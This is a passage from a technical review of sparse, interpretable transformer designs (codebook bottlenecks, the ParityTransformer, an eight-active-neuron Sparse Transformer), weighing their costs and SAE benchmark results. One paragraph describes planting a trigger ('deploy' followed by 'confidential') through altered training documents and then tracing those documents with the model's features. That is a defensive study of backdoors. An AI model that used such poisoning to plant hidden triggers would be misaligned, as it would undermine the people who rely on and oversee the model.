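Tamkin and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models, a one-layer model with 21 million parameters on children's stories and a larger model with 410 million on Wikipedia articles. In the larger model, eight active codes per attention head raised the loss from 2.41 to 2.74. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters, about three fifths fewer, had a loss of 2.72. With 64 active codes per head, the loss was 2.55. Codebooks on the MLP layers with 100 active codes raised the loss to 3.03, although the same setting did not raise it in the story model.

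The researchers then looked for codes that stayed on for more than half of a passage and seemed to track its topic. Activating these codes while the model wrote made it mention the topic far more often. In the larger model, 7.5 per cent of ordinary samples mentioned football. This rose to 47.5 per cent when the researchers set one code in each relevant codebook to football, and to 95 per cent when they set all eight. The topic often appeared only many words later, where it fitted the text.

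These codes clearly affect the output, but they don't necessarily represent single features, because the researchers selected them by hand for a topic. A comparison between codes and neurons has a similar problem. The codes had over 30 per cent higher average precision on simple text patterns, such as years beginning with 2, but the researchers had chosen the patterns by looking for codes that seemed simple.

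Both steered language models had codebooks only on their attention heads. Their MLP layers, where researchers usually worry about polysemantic neurons, still read from and wrote to the residual stream without a bottleneck.

### Computing a direction from the bits of its index

In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) put a sparse bottleneck in front of every MLP layer. Their ParityTransformer comes in two sizes, with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and its main version activates 48 of roughly 32,768 features for each token.

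A learned dictionary of this size would use a lot of memory and memory bandwidth. In a 24-layer model with 2,048 dimensions, an encoder and a decoder for 32,768 features in every layer contain 3.2 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model itself. The hardware also has to load a feature's direction from memory each time it uses the feature, even if only one token in the batch needs it.

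The ParityTransformer computes most feature directions instead of storing them. It first writes the feature's index in binary. Each of the direction's *d* coordinates has a fixed list of bit positions, and the model counts the 1s in those positions. The coordinate is +1/√d if the count is even and −1/√d if it is odd. The model is named after the count's parity, meaning whether it is even or odd.

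A small example has four dimensions and three-bit indices. The first three coordinates check bits 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and the fourth checks bits 1 and 2 together.

| Feature | Bits | Ones counted for each coordinate | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 101 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | (−½, ½, −½, −½) |
| 3 | 011 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | (½, −½, −½, −½) |
| 6 | 110 | 1, 1, 0, 2 | (−½, −½, ½, ½) |

The signs of features 5 and 3 agree in two coordinates and differ in two, so their overlap is zero. Features 5 and 6 agree in only one, so their overlap is −0.5. In general, two sign patterns that differ in Δ of the *d* coordinates have an overlap of 1 − 2Δ/d. A good dictionary therefore needs patterns that differ in about half of their coordinates.

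Mack and colleagues choose the lists of bit positions with a construction from the theory of error-correcting codes, which studies sets of binary strings that differ from each other in a controlled number of positions. They say that the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 suggested it. The construction yields up to d² patterns, or about a million for d = 1024. For d = 2048, the lists fit in a table of 2,048 rows with 22 bits each, which takes less than 6 kilobytes.

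The first *d* features are an exception. Each is one coordinate of the layer's input, so the model can read its strength without computing an inner product.

The bottleneck's directions are fixed, so the model has to learn activations that fit them, whereas an SAE learns directions that fit the model's activations. Mack and colleagues hypothesise that any large set of nearly orthogonal directions will produce interpretable features when used as a sparse bottleneck. They did not compare such a set with a learned dictionary in the same position, so their results don't show how much the choice of directions matters.

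### Searching from parents to children

The model also has to find the best features without comparing the input with all of them, so it arranges the features in levels and gives each feature a fixed set of children on the next level. Each child's index is its parent's index with certain bits flipped.

In the example above, flipping the first two bits of feature 5 (101), which are the bits set in feature 6 (110), gives feature 3 (011). Multiplying the signs of features 5 and 6 entry by entry gives (+, −, −, −), the signs of feature 3. A child's direction is therefore its parent's direction with some signs reversed, and the same reversals apply to every parent. The model can multiply the input by the parent's signs once, then compare the result with a single fixed list of patterns. Graphics processors do this comparison quickly because it is an ordinary matrix multiplication.

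The version with three levels works as follows:

1. It reads the 1,024 coordinates and keeps the 16 with the largest magnitude.
2. Each of these has 256 children. The model scores all 4,096 and keeps the best 32.
3. Each of those also has 256 children. The model scores 8,192 candidates and keeps the best 64.

This takes 12,288 inner products, while comparing the input with every feature would take more than 131,000. However, the model checks at most about an eighth of the second level for any one token, and it can't select a feature that closely matches the input if none of that feature's parents is active. The hierarchy also has no built-in meaning, since flipping bits doesn't make a child more specific than its parent. Training has to arrange the features so that useful ones can be found together.

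In early experiments, up to 90 per cent of features stopped firing during training. The researchers fixed this by ranking each feature by how many standard deviations its score was above its running average. After decoding, they also rescaled the rebuilt vector to the length of the original, which made training more stable.

### How much overlap remains

For any two different directions φᵢ and φⱼ in the dictionary, Mack and colleagues prove that

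|φᵢ · φⱼ| ≤ 2/√d + 1/d

This is about 0.063 for d = 1024 and 0.045 for d = 2048. The guarantee is useful only when the stream is wide. In four dimensions, the formula gives 1.25, which adds no constraint because unit vectors never overlap by more than 1.

The algebra limits the overlap between features but can't eliminate it. For 32,768 features in 1,024 dimensions, the earlier lower bound on squared overlaps implies a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.0308, and random directions would have 0.0313. The algebra can therefore barely reduce the average overlap, but it does prevent pairs with very large overlaps. By a rough calculation, the largest overlap among that many random directions would be around 0.19, three times the maximum the algebra allows.

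The value the model reads for a feature also depends on how the overlaps add up. With 48 active features of equal strength, the typical error in reading an absent feature is √(48/1024), or 0.22, in the smaller model and 0.15 in the larger one. If all 1,024 coordinates of the smaller model were active, the typical error would be about 1. So the gain over a dense input comes mostly from having few active features.

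The proof limits the overlap between any two features, but it doesn't guarantee that the total overlap from many features is small. If eight active features all overlapped with an absent one by the maximum amount and in the same direction, they would produce a false reading of 0.51. With 48 active features, 16 of which are single coordinates and overlap less, the false reading could reach about 2.5. Such coincidences should be rare, but training might make them more or less common than they would be by chance.

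A more important exception arises because the bottleneck ranks features by magnitude and lets their strengths be negative. Mack and colleagues found that a feature's positive and negative activations usually had unrelated meanings, so their interpretability tests count them as two features. These two features point in exactly opposite directions, with an overlap of −1, so they cancel each other if they occur together, like the opposite pairs in Elhage and colleagues' toy network. The model therefore superposes features in a way that the bound doesn't cover.

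### What the bottleneck costs

The researchers trained every ParityTransformer on 20 billion tokens. A dense model with 1.3 billion parameters reached about the same loss with 3.0 billion tokens, and one with 200 million parameters did so with 2.13 billion. The ParityTransformer therefore needed 6.7 times as much text at the larger size and 9.4 times as much at the smaller. Each token also took 1.2 to 2.1 times as long as in the dense model. A stored dictionary with a plain TopK search took 3 to 16 times as long, and its largest version ran out of memory.

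Mack and colleagues estimate that the larger model takes 8 to 14 times as much computing time to train as a dense one of similar ability. The upper figure seems to combine the larger model's token ratio with the longest time measured for the smaller one. Using the larger model's own times, 1.22 and 1.55, would give about 8 to 10.

The token ratio is uncertain because it depends on how the dense model was trained. Training runs usually end by lowering the learning rate, which reduces the loss further. According to the card for *vanilla-large-20B*, a dense model partway through a much longer run needed between 5.35 and 5.98 billion tokens to match the ParityTransformer, a ratio of about 3.5. The ratio of 6.7 is fairer because it compares the ParityTransformer with a dense model trained on 3.0 billion tokens, and both had completed their schedules. For an earlier variant of the same size, *vanilla-24L2048-parity-cold*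 gives 3.8 billion tokens against 20 billion, a ratio of 5.3.

At the smaller size, the dense model had stopped early. Mark Henry, a co-author of the paper, re-measured with *vanilla-small-20B* and published ratios of 7.6 for two levels and 6.3 for three. That dense model was also partway through its training run when it was compared, so a completed schedule might give a higher ratio. When both kinds of model are trained on 20 billion tokens, the dense one is better by about 0.3 nats.

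The larger ParityTransformer, when trained on cross-entropy alone, matches or beats the dense baseline on all the paper's measures of ability. The paper makes this claim about ParityTransformers in general, but most of its interpretability tests used a version with two extra loss terms. That version was slightly worse than the dense model at predicting varied text and clearly worse at guessing a passage's last word, scoring 26.4 per cent against 29.3 on the LAMBADA test.

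### Editing three known circuits

If the code contains the features that the model uses, changing a few of them should be enough to change its answer. Mack and colleagues tested this on three tasks that earlier research had traced through other models:

- After a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should name Mary.
- After "The nurse said that", it usually continues with a stereotypical pronoun.
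- After "The war lasted from 1743 to 17", it should choose digits that make a later year.

The researchers paired each prompt with a second prompt that had a different answer. They changed the first prompt's code one feature at a time, always choosing the change that brought the rebuilt activations closest to those of the second prompt. After one, two and four changes, they checked whether the model preferred the new answer. The ParityTransformer needed fewer changes than four types of SAE on a dense model in all three tasks. The difference was smallest on the names task, which depends mainly on attention.

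The procedure favours the ParityTransformer in at least two ways. One is that a single change can replace an active feature with another, whereas an SAE would need two changes, one to switch off the old unit and one to switch on the new one. This is a considerable advantage when only four changes are allowed.

The choice of layers may matter even more. The researchers chose layers by replacing activations at every token, but then edited only the last token. For pronouns and years, this led them to edit layer 1 of the dense model. That early, information about "nurse" is probably still mostly at the word "nurse", so editing the last token can do little. In the ParityTransformer they edited layers 6 and 10, where attention has had more opportunity to move the information. The year task also had only 17 to 23 usable pairs per run.

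These results fit the claim that the code gives finer control, but a fair test would use the same kind of edit and the same tokens for both models.

### Steering and finding training documents

A bottleneck might also make steering less disruptive. Adding a direction to a dense model's activations can produce patterns that the model doesn't normally encounter. In the ParityTransformer, the next bottleneck removes any part of the change that its code doesn't include.

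Mack and colleagues steered the ParityTransformer and a dense model with an SAE towards 100 simple concepts, such as religion or war, and had GPT-4o-mini score the resulting text for fluency and for the presence of the concept. As they increased the steering strength, the ParityTransformer's fluency fell more slowly than the dense model's. Its highest average concept score was about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the dense model.

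Both scores are very low. The scale goes up to 2, and 0.5 means "very subtle hints" of the concept, so neither method worked well on average. The researchers steered the ParityTransformer at every layer and the dense model only at its middle layer, because those settings had worked best for each model. This is reasonable for comparing the methods as they would be used in practice, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the bottleneck.

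In another experiment, the researchers trained the smaller ParityTransformer to write "confidential" after "deploy", then used its features to search 100 altered training documents and 12,800 clean ones for those responsible. The model's own features did about as well as SAEs trained on the same model, and did not require training an SAE for each layer. With either set of features, most of the documents retrieved were clean.

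### Scores on SAEBench

Mack and colleagues used SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for SAEs, to compare layer 12 of the ParityTransformer with a TopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, both on the dense model. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested groups of units so that the smaller groups can reconstruct the input by themselves.

| Test | ParityTransformer | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.769 |
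| Auto-interpretability | 0.796 | 0.859 | 0.891 |

Sparse probing trains a classifier to detect a labelled property from a few code units. The ParityTransformer has the highest score, but its lead over the TopK SAE is only 0.016. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds to find how large a difference must be to be meaningful. For sparse probing, the threshold was 0.012 with five units and 0.035 with one, so the lead exceeds the first but not the second. These thresholds also exclude variation between training runs, which Chanin found could determine which of several similar SAEs ranked first.

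The ParityTransformer's deficit in auto-interpretability is much clearer. It scores 0.063 below the TopK SAE and 0.095 below the Matryoshka SAE, and both gaps exceed Chanin's threshold of 0.016. Its features were harder for language models to describe, even though Mack and colleagues had added a loss term that improves this score.

The ParityTransformer also had almost no feature absorption, far less than either SAE. This is impressive because Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page lists Matryoshka SAEs as the best type on this test, but the fixed directions may explain much of the result. In the earlier "snake" example, absorption gave two units an overlap of 0.71. Two different directions in the parity dictionary overlap by at most about 0.04 at this width, so a unit can't absorb another in this way. The model could still represent "snake" with one feature and compute the S from it in the MLP layer,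 in which case a search for words starting with S would miss "snake" as before.

The ParityTransformer scored 0.06 or less on the benchmark's remaining tests, which switch units off or edit them, and trailed both SAEs. Mack and colleagues note that SAEBench doesn't recommend these tests for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Chanin advises against using two of them at all, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. In his experiments, scores on the first fell as the SAEs received more training, and the second could rank SAEs in the wrong order when he knew the true features. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against the ParityTransformer.

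### What bypasses the code

Only the MLP layers are guaranteed to use nothing but the code. Attention reads the residual stream directly, including whatever the bottleneck has left out. A feature that one MLP layer never receives can therefore still move to another token or enter the code at a later layer. Mack and colleagues tried putting the bottleneck before attention as well. The loss was similar, but they kept attention dense because the features looked less interpretable.

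The MLP layer is also dense between its input and its output. Each of its neurons can respond to many of the 48 active features, and nothing limits the overlap between the vectors that the neurons write to the stream. The next bottleneck has to find its features in the sum of all the earlier layers' outputs. Like an SAE's encoder, it detects them with inner products, so interference in the stream can make it activate the wrong features.

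Even a feature that the MLP layer uses may not match a human concept. Mack and colleagues distinguish three things that researchers call features: directions that an SAE finds, components that later computation depends on, and properties of the data. Their design guarantees that later computation depends on its features, but whether those features match properties of the data has to be tested. The auto-interpretability scores suggest that they match describable properties less well than SAE features do, although a scoring model could also fail to describe a real feature.

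Unlike in ordinary language models, researchers using this design know every direction in the dictionary and the exact strength of every active feature, so they could measure the interference between dictionary features at each MLP input, token by token. Mack and colleagues report the bound on overlap but not this measurement. The figure of 0.22 for the typical error at 1,024 dimensions is therefore still a calculation, which assumes that features have equal strengths and that the pattern in which they occur together neither raises nor lowers the error.

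## A transformer with eight active neurons per layer

Korznikov and colleagues limit how many neurons are active in each MLP layer, whereas the ParityTransformer restricts only the layer's input and leaves its neurons dense. In the main version of their Sparse Transformer, at most eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer are active on any token, and those neurons produce everything the layer adds to the residual stream. They also trained versions with other widths and limits, so their experiments come closer than most to varying activation sparsity alone.

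### The layer and the 35 models

Each MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

A neuron's row of V_in is the direction it reads, which Korznikov and colleagues call its key. Its column of V_out is the direction it writes, called its value. With K = 8, the output is a sum of at most eight value vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation:

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₈v₈

Inactive neurons have activations of exactly zero, so a later normalisation step can't enlarge them the way it enlarged SoLU's weak activations. *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier design that applies TopK to a transformer's hidden states, but the model has to be moderately larger to stay competitive.

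The models have five layers, eight attention heads and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They were trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4, for about 4.9 billion tokens each. The width multiplier M is the number of MLP neurons divided by 256. It is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64, and K is 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited, which makes 35 combinations. All 35 models use the same random seed and the same order of training text.

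Some neurons stop firing during training, as code units do in SAEs. The researchers gave these neurons new random weights every 1,000 steps, but 22.9 per cent were still dead at the end in the model with M = 64 and K = 8. The share was 3.5 per cent at M = 32 and K = 8, so they chose that model for all further experiments.

### Width or sparsity?

Neurons in a wide layer might be more readable simply because features compete less for space. To check this, Korznikov and colleagues compared the sparse model with three dense ones, using the auto-interpretability test described earlier.

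| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, M = 1 | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, M = 4, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, M = 32, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, M = 32, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The comparison at equal loss rules out that the sparse model is easier to read because it is a worse language model. But the two models differ in both width and sparsity, so this comparison doesn't show which difference matters. The models in the last two rows have the same number of neurons and weights, the same seed and the same data. The only intended difference is the limit on active neurons, which adds 0.20 to the score. Making the dense model 32 times wider adds only 0.10.

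The paper describes the gain over the equal-loss model as 43 per cent. Chance is 0.5, however, and the sparse model scores 0.366 above chance, about three and a half times the equal-loss model's 0.105.

It is unclear how the gain depends on K and M, because only one of the 28 sparse models has a published score. A narrow layer with eight active neurons might do much worse, since its few neurons would have to respond to many contexts, which was the problem with the one-hot neurons of Bricken and colleagues. A layer with 8,192 neurons has about 5 × 10²⁶ possible sets of eight, so a combination of neurons can identify a context even if no single neuron does.

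It is also unclear whether training with TopK gave the neurons cleaner meanings or mainly removed weak activations that the test would otherwise have sampled. The second explanation is plausible because Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the strongest activations of ordinary neurons are already clean. Applying TopK to the finished dense model with M = 32 and scoring its neurons again would distinguish the two explanations. Even if the second is right, the improvement would still matter, because the sparse model makes its predictions without the weak activations.

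Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons, four per layer, and found a recognisable concept for each. One neuron in the middle layer fires on "lesson" in phrases such as "learned a hard lesson". At a tenth of its maximum activation, it still fires on "lesson", or on "that" in "learned that". Another neuron fires most strongly on the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising, but it also fires weakly on "that" in "one day she heard that". So even with exactly eight active neurons per layer, a neuron's weak activations can match its concept less closely than its strong ones.

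In the last layer, a neuron's value vector gives a second check on its description. One neuron fires on "sure" in "made sure", and its value vector has a cosine of 0.44 with the output direction for "to", the word that usually follows. The next highest cosine listed is 0.20, for "for".

### How much loss sparsity costs

Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the final validation losses:

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

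For the main model, M = 32 gives a factor of 0.877 and K = 8 gives a factor of 0.969. The predicted loss is therefore 1.696 × 0.877 × 0.969, or 1.441 nats, compared with a measured loss of 1.466 nats.

The formula's error for the main model, 0.025 nats, is large relative to the effects the formula describes. At M = 32, reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss from 1.397 to 1.441, a difference of 0.044, and the error is more than half of that. The formula explains 94 per cent of the variation across the grid, so it describes the general trend well, but it is too imprecise to estimate how much a particular design raises the loss.

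The researchers calculate from the two exponents that a model can go from K = 64 to K = 8 without losing performance if its layers become about 2.3 times wider. Going from no limit to K = 8 requires a larger increase in width. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense model with the same loss, which has M = 4.

Skipping inactive neurons avoids only part of this computation. The model has to compute all 8,192 inner products with the keys to determine which eight neurons to keep. That takes about 2.1 million multiplications per layer and token, while adding up the eight value vectors takes only another 2,048. The dense layer with 1,024 neurons needs about 0.52 million in total, so the sparse layer needs four times as many. This is far less than the factor of 100 to 1,000 for weight-sparse transformers, but it counts only multiplications in the MLP layers, not running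 time on real hardware.

The paper suggests that larger sparse models are computationally feasible because mixture-of-experts models widen their layers by a factor of 8 to 64 without a proportional increase in computation. But those models save computation by not evaluating most of their neurons, while plain TopK has to evaluate all of them. A larger TopK model would probably need something like the ParityTransformer's hierarchical search, which might miss the best neurons.

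Allowing more active neurons lowered the loss at every width. If having fewer active neurons did reduce interference, the benefit did not make up for having fewer terms to compute with.

### Circuits of about 12 neurons

Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98 per cent. Using the circuit search described earlier, Korznikov and colleagues found that eleven neurons were enough for a faithfulness of 0.96. Setting those eleven to zero in the full model cut the probability to a fifth of its original value.

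Some of the eleven neurons fire on the words "for", "something" and "to". Others represent a named character or a state related to hunger. Those in the later layers promote verbs, including "eat". Setting the hunger neuron to minus five times its normal activation made "eat", "eating" and "ate" much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" more likely.

The researchers repeated the search for 15 more prompts. Of the 16 prompts, 15 reached a faithfulness of 0.95 within 50 neurons, with a median of 12 and a range from 3 to 49. Small circuits did not always contain every neuron that mattered. After "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but removing them left 90 per cent of the word's original probability. Evidently the model has other ways to predict the word. Removing 20-neuron circuits reduced the probability of the predicted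 word to a fifth or less for 11 of the 16 prompts.

As a baseline, the researchers removed 11 random neurons, which changed almost nothing. But almost any random set would give that result. The prompt has ten words, so if each is one token, at most 400 of the model's 40,960 neurons are active anywhere in it, and about nine in ten random sets of 11 would include none of them. Removing 11 random *active* neurons would be a more demanding comparison.

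Also, no comparable result exists for a dense model. The circuit of about 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B had to work across a set of sentences, and they counted the same neuron at two positions as two nodes. They also set the neurons outside the circuit to their averages, while Korznikov and colleagues set them to zero. Zero is the normal value for a neuron that fires on one token in a thousand, so setting neurons to zero disturbs the Sparse Transformer less than it would a dense model. The difference between 200 and 12 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of sparsity. Running the same search on the dense models in the grid would give much better evidence.

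### Squeezing 8,192 neurons into 1,024

According to the superposition hypothesis, a dense layer approximates a much wider sparse one. Korznikov and colleagues tested part of this by training a narrower, dense layer with 1,024 neurons to produce the same outputs as the sparse model's middle MLP layer from the same inputs. The dense layer's squared error was 7.8 per cent of the size of the signal.

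They then measured which student neurons respond when a given teacher neuron is active. For each teacher neuron, they averaged every student neuron's activation over the inputs on which the teacher neuron fired, and rescaled the averages to sum to 1. Typically, about 20 student neurons accounted for 80 per cent of this total. In the other direction, about 150 teacher neurons accounted for 80 per cent of a student neuron's total.

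The 160 follows almost directly from the 20, since linking each of 8,192 teacher neurons to 20 student neurons makes 163,840 links, or 160 for each student neuron. The 20 is more informative, because an even spread would take 819 student neurons to reach 80 per cent. The student therefore gives each feature a fairly compact group of neurons and reuses each neuron in many groups.

One student neuron, for example, combines four teacher neurons with little in common. The first responds to "own" and promotes words for body parts, and the second responds to "they" and promotes verbs. The third responds to "together" and the fourth to "upon", presumably in "once upon a time".

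These links measure which neurons fire together, so they probably overstate how many features a student neuron represents. Eight teacher neurons can be active at once, and a student neuron that responds to only one of them will also appear linked to the others that often fire with that one. The same problem affects the finding that teacher neurons that often fire together map to similar student neurons, because two teacher neurons that always fired together would have identical averages whatever the student had learned.

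The weights provide better evidence. Korznikov and colleagues averaged the teacher's key and value vectors, weighted by link strength, and compared the result with each student neuron's weights. The cosine similarity was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the links. A student neuron's weights therefore resemble a mixture of the features it responds to, although the mixture accounts for only about 36 per cent of their squared length.

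The experiment goes further than the toy networks as evidence on superposition because its features came from training on text instead of from the experimenters. It shows that a dense layer can approximate a wide sparse one by sharing neurons among features, but not that ordinary training produces such a layer, because the student was trained to copy a sparse teacher instead of to predict text. A natural next step would be to compare the student with the dense model at M = 4, which has the same number of neurons per layer and reached the teacher's loss by itself.

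### Recovering the known neurons

The Sparse Transformer provides something close to a list of true features, because each MLP layer's output is by construction a sum of at most eight known value vectors. Korznikov and colleagues used this list to compare an SAE with a transcoder on the middle layer. Each had 8,192 units, with eight active at a time. The SAE reconstructed the layer's output, while the transcoder predicted that output from the layer's input and so had to imitate the layer's computation.

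For each true value vector, they found the unit with the most similar output direction and recorded the cosine similarity between the two. The table shows the average similarities, and its last column gives the squared error of the transcoder and of the SAE, relative to the size of the signal.

| Type of sparsity | Transcoder cosine | SAE cosine | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 8 | 0.709 | 0.464 | 0.009 / 0.036 |
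| TopK, K = 4 | 0.661 | 0.378 | 0.024 / 0.068 |
| TopK, K = 16 | 0.720 | 0.469 | 0.007 / 0.025 |
| BatchTopK, K = 8 | 0.701 | 0.411 | 0.010 / 0.045 |
| Matryoshka, K = 8 | 0.559 | 0.365 | 0.036 / 0.053 |

The first row is the main comparison, for which the paper's text gives the SAE's cosine as 0.465. The transcoder outperformed the SAE in every row, even where its rule for choosing units differed from the model's. Its advantage therefore doesn't depend on copying the architecture exactly.

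Neither method recovered the neurons precisely. A cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, and 0.465 to one of 62 degrees. By a rough calculation, the best match among 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.24, so the SAE is closer to chance than its score suggests. Yet it reconstructed the output with an error of under 4 per cent, so a low reconstruction error appears to be poor evidence that an SAE has found the directions a model uses.

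Interference is a plausible explanation. The SAE has to identify the eight active neurons from the sum of their value vectors in 256 dimensions. For random directions and equal strengths, the earlier formula √(K/d) gives a typical error of 0.18 in the reading of an inactive neuron. About 19 of the 8,184 inactive neurons would then read above half strength, and one of them could easily be selected in place of a weakly active neuron. The transcoder avoids this problem because it receives the same input as the model's neurons. Korznikov and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that the SAE can learn directions that are convenient for reconstruction without having to reproduce the computation.

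Transcoders also find real neurons outside this testbed. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and looked for units whose input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these units made up 6 to 37 per cent of the dictionary but 58 to 83 per cent of its activations.

Transcoder units that matched a neuron were also more likely to recur across training runs. In transcoders with about 32,000 units, 94 per cent of the matching units had a close counterpart in a second run, compared with about 9 per cent of the others. The other units may still describe real features, and many look interpretable, but it is harder to show that they belong to the model and not to one particular transcoder. Few units matched neurons in the early layers, so the agreement between transcoders and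 neurons is not a general property of language models.

### Overlap in the residual stream

Even if every neuron in the Sparse Transformer were perfectly monosemantic, each layer would still write 8,192 value vectors into a stream of 256 dimensions, so many of those vectors would have to overlap. Dividing the earlier lower bound on the total squared overlap, n(n−d)/d, by the n(n−1) ordered pairs gives the smallest possible average, and the largest squared overlap can't be below the average:

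largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

This is the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues include among the limits on feature directions. For value vectors scaled to length 1, the layer's dimensions (n = 8,192 and d = 256) give a bound of √(7,936 / 2,096,896), or about 0.06. Korznikov and colleagues don't report this figure or the overlaps in their trained models.

An overlap of 0.06 is harmless by itself, but 0.06 is only a lower bound on the largest overlap. For the same number of random directions, the largest overlap would be around 0.33. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out that the bound also doesn't determine which pair overlaps or how much that harms a given task.

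Overlap is not always harmful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that a network can arrange correlated features so that they support one another's reconstruction. In the circuit for "eat", several neurons in the later layers push towards the same word. Their value vectors should overlap, and the overlap strengthens the right prediction. Counting every overlap as an error would therefore be misleading.

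For neurons with unrelated meanings, the error depends on how many are active. One layer adds at most eight value vectors, which gives the typical error of 0.18 calculated above. But the vectors from earlier layers remain in the stream, so by the end of the model each token can have 40, which raises the typical error to 0.40 if their directions are random and their strengths are equal. The stream also contains the token's embedding and whatever attention has added from other tokens.

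Attention may be an even tighter bottleneck. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* predicts superposition in the queries, keys and values of attention heads as well as in the residual stream. If the 256 dimensions are split evenly among the eight heads, as is usual, each head has 32. Fitting 8,192 directions into 32 dimensions would raise the lower bound on the largest overlap from 0.06 to 0.18. A head doesn't need to distinguish all of these directions, but nothing in the design limits it to reading only a few.

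The sparse layer probably causes less interference than a dense layer of equal width, since it adds far fewer vectors to the residual stream. How much less depends on how strongly the dense layer's neurons activate and how much the vectors in each model learned to overlap. Training might even have left the sparse model with larger overlaps, as it did with rarer features in Elhage and colleagues' toy network.

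Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 models in the grid, with checkpoints from every tenth of training. Researchers could use them to test directly whether interference between neurons fell along with the number of active ones. They could hold M fixed, measure the overlaps between value vectors as K falls from unlimited to 8, and multiply those overlaps by the real activations on each token.

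### One seed, simple stories and the Dragon Hatchling

All 35 models started from the same seed, so the confidence intervals for the scores cover the choice of neurons but not the variation between training runs. The SAE comparison used three seeds, but only for the SAEs and transcoders, which were all trained on the same underlying model. Another seed is unlikely to eliminate a gap of 0.20 at equal width, but it could change small differences in loss between neighbouring models.

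The training text probably matters more. TinyStories has a simple vocabulary and many stock phrases, and the model has 40,960 neurons, so it can use a separate neuron for "from that day on" or for being tired from playing. Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, too, could have monosemantic neurons without a higher loss only when they had more neurons than features. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their neurons capture surface patterns, characters' states and simple story conventions, and that a model this size is too small for abstract reasoning and world knowledge.

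Larger models may not have enough neurons for such specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to 1,500 two-word phrases from web text. For 75.6 per cent of the phrases, the best transcoder unit fired on the phrase in its strongest example. The figure was close to zero for neurons in ordinary dense models and 20.1 per cent for those in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons. A sparse layer for general text would probably have to be very wide to give each such phrase its own neuron.

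*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes a different architecture, a language model built as a network of locally interacting neurons and loosely modelled on the brain. Its activations are sparse and never negative, and its designers claim to achieve this sparsity at larger sizes without a loss in performance. Its working memory consists of connections between neurons that strengthen as the model reads, and particular connections strengthen when a particular concept comes up.

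Kosowski and colleagues report monosemantic units in models with fewer than 100 million parameters. They also report that the architecture rivals GPT-2-style transformers on language and translation when trained on the same data with the same number of parameters, from 10 million to 1 billion. If that result holds up, sparse activations do not require anything close to the eightfold width of the Sparse Transformer.

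But the Dragon Hatchling changes the attention mechanism, the memory and the feed-forward layer at once, so comparing it with GPT-2 can't isolate the effect of sparse activations the way the equal-width comparison does. Its feed-forward layer also connects neurons through low-rank matrices, so their signals pass through a space with fewer dimensions than there are neurons. The argument about overlap in the residual stream therefore applies there too.
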